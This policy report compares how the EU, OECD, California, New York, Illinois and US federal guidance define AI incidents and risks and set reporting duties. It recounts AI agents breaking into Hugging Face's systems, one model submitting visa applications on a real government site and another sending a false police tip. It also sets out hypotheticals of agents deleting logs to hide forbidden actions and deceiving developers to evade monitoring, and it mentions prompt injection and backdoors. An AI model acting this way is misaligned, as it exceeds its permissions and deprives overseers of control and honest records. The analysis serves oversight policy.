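# AI incident reporting and risk monitoring when regulators and safety institutes define incidents and risks differently

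## Incidents, risks and the bodies that track them

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack was reportable on one reading of EU law. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the EU's AI Act covered it but may not cover future incidents. Lawyers dispute whether it was reportable under EU law, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act mostly leaves out research and testing before a model's release, though a European Commission official quoted in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* says it can apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. California said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, its law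 on the most capable AI models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Government safety institutes had the most interest in the hack but no right to be told about it.

AI incident reporting means telling a public body or the public about an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such reporting systems. For general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that people can put to many uses, reporting duties are recent. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted four jurisdictions with such duties in November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. California's law, SB 53, has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Each law defines a reportable event in its own way,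 and the bodies that study AI failures use other definitions.

### From risk to serious incident

A loose step on an office staircase is a hazard, a condition that could hurt somebody. Risk combines how likely a fall is with how bad it would be, so the same step carries more risk on the busy main stairs than on the way up to a rarely visited attic. If a clerk trips but grabs the rail and walks on, that is a near miss. A visitor tripping and spraining a wrist is an incident, and somebody falling the whole flight and dying is a serious incident.

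A loose step is the same hazard whether someone stumbles on it or dies in a fall. A building manager who hears that a clerk stumbled can repair the step before a visitor falls, whereas a manager who hears only about deaths learns of it too late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes the same case for AI, arguing that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once.

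Specialists disagree about whether a near miss is an incident. Wei and Heim count it as one, alongside events that did cause harm. They separate incidents from two earlier conditions that are not yet events: a hazard, such as a loose step behind a locked door, and a "situation", in which the hazard is exposed to the outside world, as when somebody unlocks the door. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, classifies near misses as hazards instead. Wei and Heim would therefore record three incidents in the staircase example, and the OECD would record two.

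### The OECD's definitions of 2024

The OECD's terms come closest to a neutral vocabulary, because no regulator enforces them and officials from several governments helped shape them. Perset and Aranda (2024) set them out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. The expert group behind the work had four co-chairs, including an official from the European Commission and another from NIST, the US standards agency. Two researchers who had helped develop the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also contributed, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology*.

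| OECD term | What it requires | On the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to an AI incident | The loose step; the clerk's stumble |
| Serious AI hazard | The same, where the plausible result is a serious incident or a disaster | A loose step at the top of a long stone flight |
| AI incident | Actual harm, to which the AI system led directly or indirectly | The sprained wrist |
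| Serious AI incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of rights; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment | The fatal fall |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources | None: a fall on the stairs cannot overwhelm a town |

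The definition of an ordinary incident drops the word "serious" but covers the same four kinds of harm: harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under health, and financial or reputational damage to a company under property. Use includes misuse, and harm can also arise before release, for instance if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected material. Because the definitions cover a "series of events", many small incidents can together count as a serious one.

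The OECD deliberately left two words open to interpretation. Perset and Aranda attach no probability to "plausibly" and leave each jurisdiction to decide what is "serious". The OECD's commentary, *Name it to tame it*, explains that the drafters wanted regulators to share reference points while each stayed free to choose which incidents and hazards to address. As a result, two countries can adopt the same wording and still record different events.

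The OECD's scale also classifies events by harm, so it has no obvious place for an AI agent that ignores its operator's limits but hurts nobody. US federal guidance of October 2026 covers such cases with the term "control incident", which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits or oversight its operator imposed. Hoefer notes that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. His example is a model being tested at Anthropic that could not load a practice form, found the real one on a US State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident. It might be only a hazard on the OECD's scale.

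Both approaches now exist within NIST. In the May 2026 NIST slides *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon proposed separating attacks on AI systems from "AI-induced incidents". Their working definition of an AI-induced incident required the system to have caused harm. The October guidance, which NIST co-authored, has no such requirement.

### Who wants reports, and who can demand them

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the strongest powers. Providers of models with systemic risk (the AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models) must notify the Commission of serious incidents without undue delay. The Office's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, and by 1 September it had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe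 de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). It can seek technical documentation and accounts of particular events, either by simple request or by formal decision. Because incident reports must describe corrective measures, the Office uses them partly to check the provider's remedy.

Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, are to go through a separate channel to national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules in each EU country. These authorities can also demand documentation and order unsafe products off the market.

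Under California's SB 53, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The larger ones must also send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General, rather than Cal OES, can sue for up to $1 million per violation (*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, The National Law Review, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and to let government verify companies' claims about their safety practices. New York's law gives a comparable role to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

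The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models, often before release and by agreement with the developer, and has no statutory power to compel a report. It looks for evidence of what models can do and how their safeguards fail, whether or not anybody has been harmed. Its US counterpart at NIST is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The October guidance asks developers to share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI, but this sharing is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST plans to turn what it learns into guidance, including an update of its core incident-response publication and new work on logging and evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.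 The US government may yet move towards mandatory reporting. Hoefer reports that a White House task force said in October that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, and then put an official in charge of designing the process.

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates what AI agents can do on their own, has no public authority. It depends on the access and records that developers choose to give it, which it uses to reconstruct how agents behaved and to publish findings that outsiders can examine.

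Public incident databases cannot require companies to answer questions. The AI Incident Database and two similar projects, AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database, take submissions from volunteers, filter them and publish the result, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from public sources, chiefly news reports. These databases are good at making harm visible, but Wei and Heim point out that they often lack information engineers could learn from, and that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. An event inside a developer's test environment may never reach the databases.

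Most bodies that can legally require incident reports must apply a statutory threshold, while those with the widest interests rely on voluntary cooperation. The AI Office is a partial exception because it can request information without waiting for a reportable incident. Giving the institutes more power may not be enough. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine US industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because a company that expects a fine has reason to keep quiet. They use aviation safety reporting as their model of a voluntary system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed that system over entirely to NASA, which does not regulate them and can promise reporters anonymity and some protection from liability.

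It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. A pilot can report anonymously, but any detailed account of an unreleased model's behaviour identifies the one company developing it. Hoefer adds that a candid report on what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure.

### The route of a report

Whatever body stands at the end of it, a report travels through five steps: detection, classification, notification, onward sharing and learning.

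Companies detect an event before any legal definition applies to it, but definitions still influence detection because companies build monitoring for the events they expect to have to explain. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said conventional network monitoring can miss unauthorised actions by an AI agent. Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody has looked for it. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs only after the Hugging Face attack, and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to notice, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at a security firm.

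Differences in definition do the most damage at classification, when the developer compares an event with each law that might apply and decides, usually alone and at first in private, whether it qualifies. Suppose an office building answers to two inspectors, one who asks about deaths and one who asks about any injury. If a visitor hurts a wrist, the manager reports it only to the second inspector. If a clerk stumbles but is unhurt, the manager reports it to neither, and no record exists unless the manager keeps a private log. AI incidents can be harder to classify because the threshold itself may be unclear. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the AI Office knew of a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI about it, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv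 also notes that the EU AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an event must be before the duty to report applies.

An event that passes this test goes to the designated recipient, but the report can lose detail. A form built around injuries may have no place to record how an agent got past its controls, which an evaluator would want to know. Companies can also talk to regulators outside the formal channel. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the summer's hacking incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Such briefings may be quick and frank, but they are hard to compare because they need not follow common categories.

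NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish reporting, which is formally notifying a designated authority about a qualifying event, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Organisations can share only information that someone has collected. For example, a regulator that collects only cases of actual harm could not tell UK AISI how often agents nearly escape their test environments.

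Every gap in the earlier steps also affects the last step, learning. Hoefer suggests that with enough reports, analysts could see which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm. To do this, analysts need to know when two reports describe the same kind of event, so participants in the NIST workshop asked for consistent terms and common reporting formats.

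In aviation, where reporting systems use matching categories, analysts can estimate how many incidents go unreported. The longer 2025 version of Wei and Heim's paper cites a study by Dolbeer, who estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and some of their reports added detail to cases already on file. Analysts can merge the duplicates because all the systems define a bird strike the same way. Nobody can yet produce a comparable figure for AI incidents, and a year without reports in California could mean either that no incidents occurred or that none met the state's reporting criteria.

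## What each law counts as a risk and as an incident

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers many kinds of harm but excludes most events before a model's release. California's law covers a model's whole life, including internal use by its developer, but three of its four types of reportable event require actual harm. Under US federal guidance, an event can count as an incident without causing harm, but the guidance excludes anything an attacker tricks an AI agent into doing.

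The definitions differ on six points: the kind of harm, its severity, how directly the AI must have caused it, whether it must already have happened, the stage the AI had reached, and whether the rule covers a model or a product built on one. A single word can decide whether an event counts. For example, the word "irreversible" in the EU's definition excludes most power cuts.

### Risk under the EU AI Act

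The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Systemic risk is narrower and must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers. For example, a fault in a model may affect every bank that licenses it, whereas a faulty script that one bank writes for its own chatbot affects only that bank.

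*Recital 110*, an explanatory note that precedes the articles of the European Union's AI Act, gives examples of risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. According to the recital, these risks can arise at any point in a model's life.

A company's list of systemic risks is a poor guide to what will appear in its incident reports. Some of those risks could come true without producing a serious incident. If a popular model gave thousands of voters the wrong election date, the harm to a democratic process would fall within systemic risk. But if nobody died and no infrastructure failed, it would be a serious incident only if it also infringed a legal obligation that protects the right to vote. A serious incident can also occur without pointing to any systemic risk, as when software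 for reading X-rays misses one patient's tumour and she dies.

### The four harms in a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms. The Act does not define "incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the vague or missing definitions, which make it hard for companies to design a reporting process.

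The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the most detailed official attempt to fill the gaps. Article 73, which sets out the reporting duty for high-risk systems, required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and opened a consultation on the draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have adopted a final version.

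The guidance has also become less urgent. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Until these rules apply, Article 73 covers few if any systems. The draft is best treated as evidence of how the Commission interpreted the Act in 2025.

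On that reading, incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Nearly any fault could therefore begin a serious incident, and the harm that follows decides whether it counts. The draft interprets the four harms like this:

- Death or serious harm to health includes life-threatening injuries, conditions that require a hospital stay, and temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function. Psychological illness counts if it impairs day-to-day functioning.
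- Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Examples of irreversible damage are the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct and the destruction of a substation that would take years to replace.
- Infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights must interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.
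- Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For the environment, the main factors are how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether nature or people can reverse it.

If a faulty AI system cuts off a city's electricity for two days and engineers then restore it, the blackout probably doesn't count as a serious incident in itself, although a death during it would. According to the draft, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, also covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe operational disruption. The same blackout could therefore appear in the EU's cybersecurity figures but not in its AI figures.

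The Act does not require an infringement of rights to be serious, so the draft adds the tests of significance and scale. The European Commission argues that without them, authorities would receive reports that call for no action. But the tests exclude some cases that matter a good deal to the person involved. One of the draft's examples of indirect harm is a lender refusing a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. A single refusal would not pass the large-scale test. Financial loss is also hard to treat as harm to property, because a test of whether a damaged object still works does not easily apply to money lost from a bank account.

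Some deaths involving AI may be missing from the AI Act's figures. For AI in medical devices, the European Union's *Article 73* limits reports to infringements of fundamental-rights obligations, because device makers already report injuries under medical-device law. The case of the patient with the missed tumour would therefore go to the medical-device authorities, and a researcher who counted only AI Act reports might wrongly conclude that medical AI sometimes discriminates but never causes deaths. A similar limit applies to some other high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent duties under other laws.

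### How closely the AI must have caused the harm

The Commission's draft gives the broad phrase "directly or indirectly" a conventional legal meaning. An incident caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. This applies even if a human decision came between them. For example, if a doctor follows an AI system's incorrect analysis of a scan and chooses the wrong treatment, the system indirectly caused the resulting harm.

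The draft narrows the phrase to harm that arises while somebody is using the system as intended or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and that does not result from users' unexpected errors. If the doctor mixes up two patients' correct results, the draft does not treat the AI system as the cause of the harm.

Article 73 requires a provider to report an incident once it has established a reasonable likelihood that its system was the cause. If someone has died, the provider must report once it suspects that its system was the cause.

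However, Article 3(49) covers an incident only if it "leads to" harm, not if it merely could have. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act also included incidents that "might have led or might lead" to harm, but legislators removed those words before adopting the Act. The EU's medical-device law still uses them for its own serious incidents. If an AI system prescribes ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, medical-device law can treat this as a serious incident, but the AI Act does not.

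### A definition for systems and a duty for models

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chat application or a coding tool. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines serious incidents only for systems, but Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report them.

Often this causes no trouble. "Directly or indirectly" seems wide enough to connect a model to the harm done by products that contain it, just as an engine maker has something to report if an engine fault makes a car crash. It causes trouble when no product is involved. If a thief copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from a developer's server, that would worry a safety institute more than almost any other event, even though no AI system had malfunctioned and none of the four harms had occurred.

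The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties on general-purpose models, partly fills this gap. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights and cyberattacks, to the Act's own four harms and sets a separate deadline for reporting these breaches. It also specifies that harm to health can be mental. But the Code does not amend the Act, so a developer that has not signed it could argue that a theft with no further consequences is outside Article 3(49).

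Even signatories have no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that causes no concrete harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out.

The Act's coverage also depends on a model's stage of development. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, so a company's unreleased research model may not count as a "model" under the Act, however capable it is. The Act's wider exemption for research and testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes its test environment. The Act's definition of real-world testing does little to settle the question, because it describes a temporary trial that somebody sets up outside the laboratory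 to gather data, whereas an escape is unplanned.

These difficulties matter more now that the high-risk rules are on hold, because the serious-incident reports currently due under the Act come mainly from providers of the most capable models, and the definition fits them worst. The Commission's draft does not help these providers, since it expressly excludes reports under Article 55.

### Harm with no single culprit

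Another objection to the draft concerns harm that several AI systems produce together. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft assumes one system, one occurrence and one line of cause and effect. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone coordinating them. They also cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems triggered one another and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes. In a submission to the Commission's consultation, they asked the Commission to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems as well as from a single system.

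The draft's causal test can miss harm that many AI systems cause together. Suppose two rival petrol stations use pricing software, and each program raises its price whenever the other does. Removing either program would stop the rise, so both count as causes. If there were twenty stations, removing any one program would leave the other nineteen still pushing the price up. No single program would pass the test, so each provider could truthfully conclude that it had nothing to report, even though the programs together caused the entire rise.

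The weakness is partly in the Commission's draft guidance and partly in the Act. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse explicitly includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, so the Commission could widen its guidance without new legislation. But Article 3(49) refers to "an AI system" in the singular, and it has no equivalent of the "series of events" in the OECD's definition. For model providers, act legal notes that one report can cover several similar incidents. This helps when one model repeats a mistake, but does little when models from several companies together cause harm.

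Better wording on causes would still not cover either of the main examples given by Fernández Ashman and colleagues. Higher petrol prices are not one of the four harms the Act lists, and the disruption from the Flash Crash was hardly irreversible, since share prices largely recovered the same day. Fernández Ashman and colleagues are right that the draft does not deal well with shared causes, but the Act's list of harms may be the bigger obstacle. The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly.

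### Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A model that cost savers $2 billion through bad investment advice would therefore fall outside the definition.

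The law then lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

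Under SB 53, only deception can be reportable when nobody has come to harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this an exceptionally high bar for a basic duty that imposes little burden. They think that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even if they do no damage. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anybody, a signatory of the EU's Code would have to report the breach, while SB 53 would not require a report.

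Several conditions narrow the deception category. For example, an AI agent doing routine programming inside a frontier developer might visit a website that the developer has forbidden, then delete the log entry that would have revealed the visit. The agent has then deceived the developer and got around its monitoring. If this happened in an experiment testing whether the agent would tamper with its logs, the developer would not have to report it. This exclusion is sensible, since a company that had to report every successful test might run fewer of them. If the agent deleted the entry during ordinary work, the developer must still decide whether one deleted log entry shows a *materially* increased risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. An agent that visited the website openly and left the log alone would not meet the definition, because it deceived nobody.

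Arnold and Llerena raise two difficulties with this category. Deception is hard to establish if it depends on what an AI agent intended. More fundamentally, the law makes a report conditional on increased risk, but a developer often cannot tell whether an event shows increased risk until somebody has investigated it, and reporting is meant to start that investigation. The second difficulty seems a stronger objection than the threshold being too high, because lowering a numerical threshold would not solve it.

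SB 53 is broader than the EU's definition in one respect. Catastrophic risk covers the development, storage, use and deployment of a frontier model, so a model can cause a critical safety incident before it is on the market. However, SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a different list: the theft of model weights, the critical failure of a developer's controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These events only had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced this list with California's. The change made the states' reports easier to compare, because a developer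 can classify an event once for all three, but it also means that all three states miss the same events.

### Control incidents in US federal guidance

The guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026 defines a control incident by the AI agent's behaviour, as significant uninstructed action against its operator's limits or oversight. Those limits can be explicit or implicit. For example, a company that tells an agent to book flights cannot be expected to have forbidden it in writing to cancel the chief executive's hotel to save money.

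The National Law Review lists examples from the guidance that don't involve hacking, such as an agent moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation. The agent that deleted its log entry would probably have caused a control incident, and the one that openly visited the forbidden website might have too, if the visit was significant enough. The classification therefore doesn't depend on what the agent intended, but operators must still judge what is "significant".

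A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary near miss, which almost caused harm, it almost caused a *loss of control* that might itself have been harmless. Suppose an agent tries to delete its log and fails because it lacks permission. For anyone to be injured, the deletion would have to succeed and the resulting loss of control would have to cause harm. The failed attempt does little damage and gives early evidence of what the agent would do with more access. Adding up "near misses" from different sources would therefore mix events of very different severity.

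The word "uninstructed" limits control incidents to actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. Suppose an agent that handles invoices receives an email with hidden text telling it to pay a stranger's account, an attack known as prompt injection, and it pays. Under the guidance, that payment counts as instructed. If the agent had made the same payment because of its own bad reasoning, the payment would be uninstructed and could be a control incident, although the company would have lost the same amount. Actions by a model in which somebody has planted a hidden backdoor also count as instructed.

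TechRadar criticises the exclusion as a blind spot for the affected organisations. But there is a reasonable case for it, because an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different remedy from one that ignores its operator, and researchers studying how agents depart from their instructions would want to keep the two separate. NIST may also cover attacks elsewhere. MeriTalk reports that NIST's planned update of its incident-response guidance may have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

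Operators may not know the cause at first. When the invoice agent makes its strange payment, investigators may need days to find the hidden text, if they find it at all. A definition that depends on the cause therefore works better for classifying events after an investigation than for deciding which ones to report in the first hours.

The federal definitions also have a limited audience. The Vanguard USA notes that the guidance is for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Companies that deploy such agents may also use it. This focus is nearly the reverse of the EU's, because the AI Act mostly exempts the stage before release.

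### China and South Korea

China and the EU were the first to require incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Under China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A chatbot's output could therefore require a report for one illegal paragraph that harmed nobody, while a dangerous failure that produced no illegal content might not require one under these measures.

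South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to set up a system to monitor and respond to AI safety incidents, and to submit the results of their risk management to the government. The Act's list of definitions does not include "safety incident", so companies' reports may describe how they prepare for incidents rather than count incidents by a fixed standard.

### Why lawmakers chose different definitions

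The EU wrote the AI Act as a product-safety law, with the usual terms such as recall, withdrawal and market surveillance. The draft guidance takes its examples of serious harm to health largely from guidance on medical devices. A definition based on harm makes sense here because an authority that may have to take a product off the market needs to know which product hurt whom.

The Act counts only events that have already caused harm. Its being a product-safety law does not explain this, because medical-device law is also product-safety law and includes events that might have led to harm. The European Commission describes the first aim of Article 73 as an early warning system, yet authorities get no warning of a dangerous fault under the Act until somebody has suffered from it. The draft's concern about reports that need no action suggests one reason to accept this delay, which is that authorities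 have limited time.

California's lawmakers wanted to prevent disasters, so they deliberately left most everyday harms out of their definition, such as those from a biased hiring tool, which other laws cover. A law with that aim should focus on the events that precede disasters, but in most cases SB 53 requires developers to report only after an injury. The regular summaries that large developers must send to Cal OES partly fill this gap because they can reveal a worrying trend, but they don't replace a prompt report of a particular event.

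The federal definitions come from cybersecurity. Security teams have long treated a broken rule as an incident even if no damage follows, because an intruder who only looks around may later steal something. US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident to include violations of security policies, and the draft EU guidance quotes a definition from NIS2 that is also based on compromised data or services and doesn't require injury. The October guidance applies the same approach to AI agents. The National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, which originate in the system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target it.

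The definitions probably also differ because reporting is mandatory under SB 53 and voluntary for the federal agencies. SB 53 carries penalties, so companies have good reason to want few, clear-cut duties. The federal agencies could define incidents broadly because nobody is fined for leaving a borderline case out of a voluntary report. A broad voluntary definition may or may not produce more reports than a narrow mandatory one.

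The table compares the definitions point by point.

| Definition | What counts, and how severe | Must harm have happened? | Link to the AI | Stage | Thing covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Significant impact on the EU market, through wide reach or effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | No | Specific to the most advanced capabilities | Any point in a model's life | Model |
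| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | Direct or indirect | Mainly after release; most earlier research and testing is exempt | System, although model providers must report too |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (EU Code of Practice) | Includes theft of model weights and cyberattacks | No further harm listed | The breach involves the model | Mainly after release | Model |
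| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident and by one of three routes | No | Material contribution | Development, storage, use or deployment | Frontier model |
| Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Weight theft or loss of control with death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception | Harm results from the theft, loss of control or catastrophic risk | Before or after release, but not deception in tests designed to provoke it | Frontier model |
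| Control incident (US federal guidance) | Significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits or oversight | No | The agent's own action, not an attacker's | Mainly training and evaluation | AI agent |
| Control near-miss (US federal guidance) | Foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | No | As for a control incident | Mainly training and evaluation | AI agent |

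## Who must report, to whom and how fast

Once an event meets one of these definitions, the developer usually has between 24 hours and 15 days to report it. Only two of the five duties compared here apply in practice in October 2026: the EU's duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and California's SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's separate duty on high-risk systems is already law, but no system yet counts as high-risk.

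The table combines the text of the AI Act with figures from two sources. METR's summary, updated in July 2026, covers the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* compares those two laws provision by provision.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Maximum fine | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Each member state sets its own | Law, but without practical effect |
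| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
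| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Similar to California's | From 1 January 2027 |

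### Article 73 after the Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. According to its preamble, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But those sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act can be in force without binding anybody. The Commission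 was discussing an earlier draft of the Omnibus and used Article 86 as its example, but the same reasoning should hold for Article 73.

A company that sells software for screening job applicants will therefore not have to report serious incidents under Article 73 before 2 December 2027, and perhaps not afterwards. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If the company released its software in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, no one would have to report a serious incident it caused in 2029. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they were already on the market.

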